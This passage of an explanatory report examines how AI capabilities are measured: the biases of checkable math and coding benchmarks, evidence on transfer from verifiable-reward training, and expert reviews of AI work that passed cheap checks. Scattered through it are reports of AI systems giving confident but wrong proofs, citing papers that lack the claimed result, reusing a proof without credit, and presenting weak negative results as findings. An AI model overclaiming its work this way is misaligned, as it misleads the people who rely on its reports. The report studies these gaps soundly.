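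An evaluator with a fixed budget also has to choose between many cheap attempts and fewer thorough ones. Attempting each of the 492 OEIS conjectures once, at up to $50 per attempt, could cost $24,600. The same money would pay for only 82 attempts at the $300 limit in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Small problem sets leave wide margins of error. If a system solves nine of ten problems, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, and if it solves seven, from about 35% to 93%.

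A longer list of problems is less informative than its length suggests if the problems are closely related. Seven of Thomas Bloom's 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum. *FrontierMath Erdős* says that one new insight might settle all seven, though this would be surprising.

Problems taken from real research are hard to rank by difficulty. In First Proof's second batch, the time mathematicians had spent on a problem was a poor guide to whether AI systems could solve it. A proposition in geometry had taken Larry Guth about two weeks, working on it a third of the time, and no AI system made substantial progress on it. A problem about an equation with random noise had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks, and one system solved it by a new route that impressed the referees.

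Evaluators can instead commission problems at a chosen level, sometimes for about $5,000 each, but some mathematicians consider such problems contrived. As a compromise, Paparas and colleagues start with a theorem from a real paper and make it harder to prove by hiding lemmas. The model only has to combine the lemmas if it is given all of them, but it has to rebuild much of the paper's argument if most are hidden.

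### Bias towards what is easy to check

A test that includes only easy-to-check tasks will be misleading if a system does better or worse on those tasks than on the rest. Suppose a fifth of a field's problems have easy-to-check answers, and a system solves 30% of these but only 5% of the others. The system would score 30% on the test, although it can solve only 10% of the field's problems.

Epoch AI says that its Open Problems favour constructions and lean towards combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially well suited to verifiable problems. Most open problems call for a general proof and so, as Adamczewski also notes, have no generator-verifier gap. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, the mathematician Dan Romik uses the Riemann hypothesis as an example. The benchmark could have accepted a disproof, because a program can check a counterexample, but not a proof.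 The format would therefore have excluded Levent Alpöge's theorem.

Benchmarks that use Lean can include general statements, but only those expressible with the definitions in Lean's library. People also select among the eligible problems. Researchers had Gemini choose 500 of 2,649 OEIS conjectures, partly for being good candidates for automated theorem-proving, which probably raised the scores. By contrast, First Proof's organizers dropped two problems from their second batch after AI models found quick routes to a solution through the literature.

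It isn't clear that AI does better on constructions than on other problems. Romik expected AI's breakthroughs over the following year to be fairly short and mostly counterexamples or rare objects. But in *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted only 78 counterexamples (21%) among OpenAI's 372 October results. On HorizonMath, GPT-5.6 Sol found new formulas and bounds but none of the missing objects. These results count against the idea that AI is good only at constructions, but they don't show how its success rates on constructions and other problems compare, because OpenAI hasn't published its failures.

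Mathematicians are also concerned that none of these problems require certain kinds of mathematical work. Daniel Litt, another member of Epoch's editorial board, says that the need for a verifier makes the benchmark miss "vast swathes of mathematical activity". *Riemann-Bench* (2026), which introduces a set of very hard problems with known answers, acknowledges that research also involves formulating conjectures, building frameworks and working without knowing whether an answer exists.

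Bloom says that solving all of Epoch's Open Problems would mean AI was at or beyond the frontier of research for "a certain type of question", but not that it was superhuman in every aspect of research. He urges readers to consider, as well as the score, whether the methods are new, whether they solve other problems and whether they change how people understand the subject. In 2026, he thought AI had progressed by combining existing ideas, and that its ability to invent new techniques was still an open question.

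### A choice for mathematical research

The table compares five kinds of task as evidence of an ability to do mathematical research. The costs include setting and grading the tasks, but not running the AI system.

| Kind of task | Cost | Likely false passes | Headroom in late 2026 | Skills covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer problems | Up to thousands of dollars to write each one; under a minute to grade | Guesses and unproved shortcuts | Almost none: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Applying theory and calculating |
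| Formal conjectures | An expert's time to check each statement; seconds to hours of computing | Proofs of a mistranslated statement | Moderate on OEIS conjectures (best score 44%); very large on Bloom's list (3%) | Proving and disproving general statements; formalization |
| Constructions | A custom program for each problem; then usually seconds | Loopholes in the program; numerical matches that aren't exact | Large, but perhaps 10–40% of Epoch's problems are unsolvable | Finding examples, counterexamples and algorithms |
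| Records | A scoring program; then usually seconds | Rounding errors; an outdated record | Unknown unless someone has proved a limit | Search and optimization |
| Expert-graded proofs | More than a day of expert time per solution | Errors that reviewers miss | Little on short proofs: the best system solved 9 of 10 | Proving, explaining and crediting earlier work |

Formal conjectures allow few false passes, cover general statements and still leave the best systems plenty of room to improve. This supports using them as the main measure, provided a mathematician chooses them in advance for their interest. Constructions are a useful second measure because they don't require formalization. If a system does well on constructions but can't prove formal conjectures, the difficulty of writing Lean may be part of the reason.

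The mix should also include a small, fresh set of expert-graded proofs. No other row covers explanation and attribution, and experts can grade work in fields that are hard to express in Lean. However, short proofs may soon be too easy to separate the best systems.

Final-answer problems are still useful for cheap tests of weaker systems. In First Proof's October batch, every solution from a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 had major errors, so how much room a test leaves for improvement depends on the system being tested. But *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that grading final answers doesn't check the reasoning. Problems that involve beating a record should be included only if people have already tried hard to beat it. Epoch retires such a problem once someone breaks the record, because the new record will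 usually have received less attention.

The evaluator should report the three scores separately. An average of 44% on one set and 3% on another would depend more on the weights chosen than on the system's ability. Even high scores on all three would support a claim only about solving problems that someone else has stated, because no row in the table covers choosing questions or developing theories.

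### A choice for software engineering

Suppose a company wants to know whether it can accept an AI system's code without human review. The system would have to work out what users need, find the relevant code in a large project, write a change that works, avoid creating security flaws and leave code that other people can maintain.

Programming contests cover algorithm design but little else on this list, and the best systems already beat the human finalists. Benchmarks like SWE-bench cover finding and changing code in real projects, but weak tests, unstated requirements and copied fixes have distorted their scores. Larger programming tasks with hidden tests, like those in *SpecBench*, also show whether features work together. Speed records cover optimization if the evaluator measures the time correctly. None of these tasks measures whether the code is clear or whether the user asked for the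 right thing.

The company would do best to use recent issues from its own private projects, grade the solutions with strengthened hidden tests, and block access to the internet and later project history. It should add a few larger tasks and have engineers review a random sample of the changes that pass. If they reviewed 100 and found 10 unacceptable, the company could estimate that between 5% and 18% of all passing changes were unacceptable, and decide whether to accept that risk.

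## Does getting better at checkable tasks improve other work?

An evaluator who can't afford expert review of real work has to assume that a system with better scores on checkable tasks also does better work of other kinds. This assumption could mean that models that score higher on checkable tasks also do better elsewhere (*correlation*), or that training a model on checkable tasks improves its other work (*transfer*).

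Scores on checkable tasks and on other work can rise together without skill transferring from one to the other. Suppose a company releases three models, training each on more mathematics than the last and also paying more writers to correct each model's essays. The models score 20%, 50% and 80% in mathematics, and readers rate their essays 3, 5 and 7 out of 10. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, even if the mathematics training did not improve the essays. A fourth model with extra training only in mathematics might write no better than the third.

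If scores on checkable tasks correlate with performance on other work, they can help a customer choose between existing models. But predicting what will happen if developers concentrate on checkable tasks requires knowing how much improvement on those tasks transfers to other work.

### How closely benchmark scores agree

Epoch AI measured how similarly pairs of benchmarks rank models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

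Other analyses calculate how much of the variation in scores a single underlying factor explains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* puts the share at about half. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks. Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical of human cognitive tests.

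The high figures for models partly reflect which models were tested. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, so including old and new ones together raises the correlations. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* suggests that the dominant factor in such analyses is largely a stand-in for model size. Krakauer found that one factor explained 92% of the variation among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when specialized reasoning models arrived. Both samples are very small.

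The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the common factor into a scale. It gives each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))).

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%. Epoch fits all the values together and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

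Most of the benchmarks in these analyses are checkable. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, and all have answer keys or tests. The ECI requires scores between 0 and 1, so Epoch AI left out rating-based benchmarks such as WebDev Arena, where people vote for the better of two web pages. *Benchmarking Real Work* argues that existing evaluations include too few tasks whose success is hard to judge. The common factor is therefore good evidence that a model strong on some checkable tasks will be strong on others, but weak evidence about other kinds of work.

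Even if one common factor fully explained AI models' scores across tasks, that would not show that getting better at one task improves the others. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce nearly the same scores. In a "deep" world, one ability governs all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each because customers want them all.

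Epoch found slight evidence for the contingent world in a second, barely significant factor. Models that scored high on this factor were good at operating computers but poor at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Claude. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that the mathematics gap had shrunk to one ECI point or less for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Outsiders can't tell whether coding practice improved the models' mathematics or Anthropic trained them on more mathematics.

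### Training on mathematics alone

Researchers can test transfer directly by training copies of one model in different ways. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen3-14B-Base, a *base model*, meaning one that has learned to predict text but not yet to act as an assistant. They trained one copy on about 47,000 mathematics problems by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. They trained other copies by *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, here written by a larger model.

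Reinforcement learning raised the average score on four mathematics tests from 27.7% to 53.8%. The average on four other reasoning tests, in science, programming, planning and medicine, rose from 30.2% to 51.0%. On four tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2%. Training the model to imitate worked solutions also raised the first two averages, but it lowered the third to 21.1% or 29.0%, depending on the style of the solutions.

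This may be because imitation changes more of the model's habits. When asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning copy departed from the base model's preferred wording at 14 tokens, while an imitation copy did so at 158, often with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematical derivation.

The gains behind the averages were uneven. About two-thirds of the rise on the other reasoning tests came from one planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. The score for following instructions barely changed, from 69.2% to 70.0%. All 12 tests have automatic scoring, so the experiment shows transfer from one kind of checkable task to others.

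### From one checkable subject to another

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time. The table shows the percentage-point change in its score on each of the four subjects.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
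| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Any kind of training improved the model's mathematics, but its logic improved much only with training on logic problems, and its puzzle-solving only with training on puzzles. The researchers suspect that the base model had seen plenty of mathematics in its original training, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out what it had learned. It had probably seen far fewer logic problems and puzzles.

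Training on one subject can also worsen a model's performance in another. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares guaranteed levels of accuracy instead of test scores. Training in one of four fields raised the guaranteed accuracy in another in nine of 12 pairings. Training on mathematics raised it in all three other fields, but training on database queries lowered it in mathematics by about four points.

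*Gym-V* (2026), which covers tasks with images, found that training on a broad mix of tasks transferred well, but training on geometry alone hurt some other skills. The paper suggests that a model can learn a default strategy that works in one subject but is wrong in another.

Results for negotiation are similar. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), training a small model to haggle in one simulated market raised its score in another from 0.174 to 0.491. Training directly on the second market raised that score to 0.838 but had almost no average effect on the five other negotiation and social tasks. Training on scheduling made the model worse at some of them.

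### From checkable answers to conversation

Advice and conversation have no answer key, so developers usually train models for them with a *reward model*, which has learned from people's preferences to score a whole reply. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared this method with training on checkable answers. Every run used the same base model as Yang and colleagues, the same training algorithm and 5,000 prompts. Only the choice of prompts and the source of the reward varied.

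MATH500 and HumanEval are automatically scored tests of mathematics and programming. On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a language model judges how often the trained model's reply is better than a reference model's. All figures are percentages.

| Prompts | Reward | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
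| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions in many subjects | Verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions in many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on checkable mathematics improved conversation, but less than chat training did. The gain was 45% as large on AlpacaEval and 71% as large on Arena-Hard. Adding more checkable questions did not close the gap. A model trained on about 46 times as many scored 30.3% on AlpacaEval, while the base model reached 34.8% after training on 1,000 chat prompts with a reward model.

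Transfer in the other direction, from chat to mathematics and code, was stronger. Chat training nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500 and HumanEval, although it never used a reference answer. A reward model may have learned to favour correct reasoning.

Some of these gains probably came from learning to give an answer at all. Yang and colleagues measured about 40% on MATH500 for the same base model at the start of training and between 58% and 66% at the end. Yin and colleagues measured 71.6% before any training, so differences in testing conditions affected the score more than training did. In Yin and colleagues' study, where few answers were badly formatted, mathematics scores rose by only six to eight points in the runs shown above.

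The programming results raise the same doubt. Qwen3-8B-Base, a larger base model, scored 32.9% on HumanEval before training and at least 84.8% afterwards. The smaller model scored 58.5% before training, and the larger one is unlikely to have known so much less about programming.

A finished assistant has already been trained to answer, so it would probably gain less from the same training. Also, the judges were language models, not people. When Yin and colleagues replaced the AlpacaEval judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the mathematics-trained model's score fell from 29.9% to 8.9% and the chat-trained model's from 61.2% to 21.9%. The order stayed the same, but the measured size of the transfer depends on the judge.

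There is less evidence about long pieces of writing. *R2-Write* (April 2026) described the value of extended reasoning for open-ended writing as largely unexplored. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that rewarding only correct answers can narrow the range of approaches a model uses. This would be a bigger problem for a novelist than for a mathematician, who may need only one reliable method.

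### New ability or greater reliability?

Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the dispute is about how training changes pass@k when the number of attempts is large.

Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time. Its pass@1 is 10%, and its pass@256 is almost 100%. After training, it solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 has risen to 54% because it is much more reliable, but its pass@256 has fallen to 60% because it can solve fewer of the problems.

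Yue and colleagues (2025) observed a pattern like this and concluded that such training does not take a model beyond what its base model could already do. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) disputes this, arguing that a model can combine simple steps it has mastered into solutions the base model never produced. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), calls the question unresolved.

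*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) supports the view that training makes only small changes. The researchers had a base model write solutions but used the trained model's choice of token at about 4% of positions. This recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The trained model was also more repetitive. In 16 attempts, it opened its solutions in only about three different ways, compared with nearly 16 for the base model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) supports the opposing view. It identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were absent early in training but present by the end.

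*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the results. During training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed on every attempt, while too much practice on easier problems reduced pass@256. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's. But repeated failure does not prove that a model lacks an ability, because a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average still has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

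Greater reliability would still be valuable in work that nobody can check, where only pass@1 matters, but it would mainly help with tasks the model could already do some of the time. This fits what Yang and colleagues found, which was large gains in familiar mathematics and small ones in unfamiliar puzzles.

### Shared skills and learned graders

The main reason to expect wider transfer is that different kinds of work share skills. A mathematician, a programmer and a policy adviser all have to divide a problem into parts, plan the order of work and notice when a step has failed. In the study by Yin and colleagues, the share of mathematics problems that the model got wrong through faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to about 20%, even when the model had trained only on chat.

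It is less clear whether training teaches a general skill of finding errors. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed what models wrote without changing how they represented arithmetic errors internally. Training could still improve error-finding in other subjects, but this result means that fewer mistakes in a model's answers are not enough to show that it does.

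Developers can also train models on work that has no exact verifier. One method is to write a *rubric*, a list of criteria, and have a language model judge whether an answer meets each one. For advice on whether a town should build a flood wall, a rubric might give two points for comparing costs, two for using local flood records, one for saying who would lose land and five for making no false claims. An answer that met all the criteria except the last would receive a reward of 5 out of 10.

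Rubrics use the generator-verifier gap, because recognizing a comparison of costs can be easier than making a good one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* applies this idea to fields without exact verifiers. But the model could earn the first five points with three superficial sentences, and checking for false claims might take as long as writing the advice.

Other methods learn from examples. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) trains a reward model to recognize expert writing, because models trained without a reliable verifier tend to write fluently but badly. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) bases its rewards on reference texts.

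The chat results suggest that learned graders can work, although the judge may have had the same biases as the reward model. If they do work, AI systems may improve at writing and advice by training on those tasks, even with little transfer from checkable ones. A rising mathematics score would then not be a reliable sign of that improvement.

### The "jagged edge"

Wei expects AI to have a "jagged edge", becoming much smarter at verifiable tasks than at others because verifiable tasks are much easier to train on. If transfer is weak, developers will have to pay for each improvement separately. Epoch AI notes that developers are already investing heavily in training tasks for particular industries. This is some evidence that transfer is limited, but a developer might buy such tasks even if transfer were strong.

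AI's strengths may not divide simply between checkable and uncheckable work, because tasks can be hard to check for different reasons. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) separates tasks with no objective standard, such as writing a beautiful poem, from those that take nearly as much work to check as to do. Its examples of the second kind include translation and finding a particular number in each of a million PDF files.

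When a check is merely expensive, spending money can solve much of the problem. A company could pay people to check 1,000 of the million files, use some of the results for training and keep the rest for evaluation. It could also generate files from tables whose contents it already knows. Checking with a second language model is cheaper, but *LLM’s Verification Problem* calls this circular when checking is as hard as solving. The second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first.

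Slow checks are harder to get by spending more money. Testing a diet on more people gives a more precise estimate of its effects, but observing its ten-year effects still takes ten years. Developers can train an AI on early signs such as weight or blood pressure, but it may then produce diets that improve those measures without improving health.

When people disagree about what counts as good, more checking may only measure the disagreement more precisely. Suppose half of a poem's readers value clarity and half value ambiguity. A reward model trained on all their ratings might favor a compromise that neither group likes. A developer could train a separate grader for each group, but would still have to choose which one to train the model on.

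## When experts judge the same work that passed the check

The most direct way to find out what an easy check misses is to have experts grade the same work. Their time is expensive, so only a few researchers have done this, mostly on small samples.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The projects' developers had spent between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue. The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its pull requests, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to merge.

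All four passing pull requests lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other faults, such as code that was hard to read or maintain. One was a false pass because it did not do its main job correctly. Faults other than incorrect behavior were about as common in the pull requests that failed the tests, so passing was a poor guide to the quality of the rest of the work.

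Some flaws can't change the result of any test. One task was to write a function that cuts text without splitting an emoji in two. The agent's version counts the characters by adding 1 to the number of breaks between them, then checks whether the total is zero. The total is always at least 1, so deleting the check would not change any output, but anyone who maintains the code has to work out why it is there.

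A patch that isn't ready to merge can still save time. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a patch that had passed the tests, about a third of the 1.3 hours the original developers took per task. The estimate is rough, the people who made it did not maintain the projects, and the sample was only four patches. Even if 60% of all passing patches were mergeable, a random sample of four would include no mergeable ones about one time in 40.

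In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger study with better-qualified graders. Four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches by five models, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

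METR used the 68% to adjust for the maintainers' strictness. Suppose a model's patches pass the tests on 60% of tasks and maintainers would merge 34%. Because maintainers accept only 68% of good human patches, METR divides the 34% by 0.68 to get 50%, which shrinks the gap from 26 points to 10. In the study, the average gap was 35 points before this adjustment and 24 after. The maintainers would have merged a little over a third of the patches that passed the tests.

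The reviewers rejected some patches for poor code quality, some for breaking other code and some for failing to fix the bug. METR had told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual. They also reviewed 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix. OpenAI found overly strict tests far more often in its audit, but it was examining tasks that a strong model kept failing.

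The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good patch by a model as a good patch by a person. Even with it, the comparison with people is unequal, because human developers usually revise their patches after feedback and the models had one attempt. METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that models are incapable of writing mergeable code. It warns against reading a 60% score as the ability to resolve 60% of a project's issues.

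### From code to released software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much software developers produce with AI tools, but nobody scored the quality of the code. The study used field data from more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for sharing code, and compared developers who adopted the tools with similar ones who had not.

Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive coding agents and 180% with autonomous ones. But projects rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. At those rates, each release involves about 2.2 times as many commits as before, though some developers may be saving their work in smaller pieces.

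Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. In the formula economists often use for this, if both kinds of effort matter equally, output is

((*A*⁻³ + *H*⁻³)/2)^(−1/3),

where *A* is AI effort and *H* is human effort, and both start at 1. Raising *A* to 2.8 while *H* stays at 1 increases output by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by only 26%.

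MIT Sloan reports that releases to popular app stores also rose, without a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. That may reflect limited demand for apps more than the quality of the new ones.

### Olympiad and university proofs

In informal tests in early 2025, o3-mini seemed much worse at proofs than at final answers. That July, OpenAI reported that one of its models scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which requires full proofs. The two models are very different, but the best systems could evidently write good olympiad proofs by then.

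Language models that grade such proofs can still overrate them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system based on Nvidia's Nemotron that attempted the 2026 olympiad. One set of model graders guided the search for proofs, and a separate jury of models graded the results. Both overrated the proofs for Problems 3 and 6, so the jury did not expose the first set's mistakes. The official graders gave each of those proofs one point out of seven and gave the other four full marks, for a total of 30 out of 42.

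*QEDBench* (2026) found a similar bias on university-level proofs. Four model judges scored the proofs higher than human experts did, by up to 0.18, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.36 on average. These errors are large enough to hide real differences between solvers. In graph theory, for example, the experts gave GPT-5 Pro an average of 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 an average of 0.50. A judge that can compare each answer with a published proof, like the one Paparas and colleagues used, is probably more reliable.

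### First Proof's three batches

First Proof uses only expert grades, so there is no score from an easier check to compare them with. The closest substitute is whether the AI system presents its answer as a proof. In February 2026, the organizers tried their first ten questions on systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The systems produced confident-sounding proofs for all ten, but only two passed expert review, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*.

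AI companies and the public then had a week to try the questions. Nobody formally graded their answers, and estimates of the number solved differ. The Harvard Mathematics Department says at least six were solved. Daniel Litt's estimate, in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, was "maybe eight", alongside "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". OpenAI thought at least five or six of its own answers were probably right, but people had picked some of them from several attempts.

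For the second batch, in June, the organizers ran the AI systems themselves and had 30 experts grade 39 anonymized solutions. At least two referees read each one. A solution with a mathematical error could pass only if the referee was sure that a specialist could fix it without anyone needing to check the correction.

Abouzaid and colleagues report that the AI systems often explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hardest ones. Some solutions claimed that "standard arguments" were enough, or cited papers that did not contain the result. A solution could pass the check and still be unpublishable. One proof about Möbius bands followed an earlier paper by Richard Schwartz line by line in places and reused his labels, but did not cite the paper.

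The third batch, in October, used a scale from −1 to 1, so a system could lose points for a wrong proof. If a right proof earned 1 and a wrong one −1, submitting a proof would raise a system's score on average only if the proof was more likely to be right than wrong. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that the evaluation in this batch took into account the burden of reading an incorrect proof.

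Anthropic's Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five of the ten problems, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). The experts accepted three of its five answers. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten and got seven right. ProofCouncil, the academic team's system, solved nine. It calls Astra and other models many times, and its run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for Astra's. First Proof reports that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems than in June.

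### Two research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model credits and access to GPUs to write a paper good enough for such a conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' work as they would a conference submission.

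The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed ideas much like the authors' own, but tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model credits unspent.

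In this case, an easy check gave the same verdict as the experts. The agents asked AI reviewers to assess their drafts dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. They also raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents needed to redesign the research but mostly added caveats instead, so recognizing poor research was evidently easier than improving it.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result. But two papers are a tiny sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own way of answering the question.

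### How large the gap is

The table compares these results. The easily obtained signals range from software tests to a system's own claim of success, so readers can't tell from the size of the gap which field has the best checks.

| Field and date | Study | Cheap signal | Experts' verdict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, August 2025 | METR, 15 patches | 4 passed the tests | None ready to merge | 27 points |
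| Software, March 2026 | METR, five models on 95 issues | About 56% passed the tests | Maintainers would merge about 21% | 35 points, or 24 after adjustment |
| Research proofs, February 2026 | First batch, as reported by The Sociable | Confident proofs for 10 of 10 questions | 2 held up | 80 points |
| Research proofs, October 2026 | First Proof, GPT-6 Astra | 10 solutions submitted | 7 correct | 30 points |
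| Olympiad proofs, 2026 | *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* | Model graders gave credit on all six problems | 30 of 42 marks | Up to 12 marks (29 points) |
| AI research, 2026 | Kirgis and colleagues | Engineering completed for both papers | Both rejected | No common scale |

### How far experts agree

Experts also make errors when they check work. The maintainers in METR's second study rejected nearly a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. Many of their objections probably concerned finishing touches, since they rated about 85% of these patches as at least 80% of the way to mergeable.

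NeurIPS tested its reviewers in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees judge the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the accept-or-reject decisions. That is a high rate because both committees rejected most papers. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers and they disagree on a quarter, each rejects half of the papers the other accepts. If each chose its quarter at random, they would disagree on 37.5% of the papers.

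This kind of disagreement matters most for borderline work. It could easily change the result for a typical conference paper, but it is unlikely to explain scores of 1 and 2 out of 6 from reviewers who were confident in their judgement. Blind review would avoid some of the bias in that study, but a blind reviewer may have only a few hours and little knowledge of the question. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that reviewers accept.

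First Proof's referees sometimes disagreed as well. In June, one referee called a solution essentially flawless, while another asked for minor revisions to it. In another solution, a referee objected to an unclear step that turned out to follow directly from a formula in some linear algebra textbooks. The editors read all the reports before giving each solution a single verdict.

### Work above the graders' level

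First Proof, like Kirgis and colleagues, chose questions that people had already answered, which makes grading easier. In the June batch, for example, one system tried to prove the opposite of the right answer, an error that is much easier to see when the grader knows the answer.

Experts can also appreciate a solution they would not have thought of. One answer to the Möbius band problem included a construction that surprised both referees. It had no diagrams and its notation was hard to follow, but the referees were impressed once they understood it.

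Without a known answer, the referee has to examine every step. Scientific American reports that models sometimes make a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation, or cite a published result as stronger than it is. First Proof keeps the refereeing manageable by choosing problems with short human solutions. For long proofs of new results, experts may have to leave the steps to a proof checker and concentrate on the formal statement.

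### Newer models

METR's second study gives only weak evidence on whether the gap in software is changing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The gap could therefore have been growing, shrinking or staying the same.

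Experts approved hardly any more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of Opus 4's failures were only in code quality, whereas the older model's patches had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on quality. It was the newest model in the study and is now more than a year old, so current models may do much better.

The improvement in mathematics is clearer. In February, several systems tried, but only two questions had AI proofs that held up in the organizers' tests. OpenAI's model solved five problems on its own in June, and its successor solved seven in October. Each round had only ten problems, and the problems differed, but the results improved each time. The clarity of the proofs is improving more slowly than their correctness, and even ProofCouncil received negative average marks for exposition on a third of its answers.

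Open-ended research has no earlier result to compare against. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers and with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.
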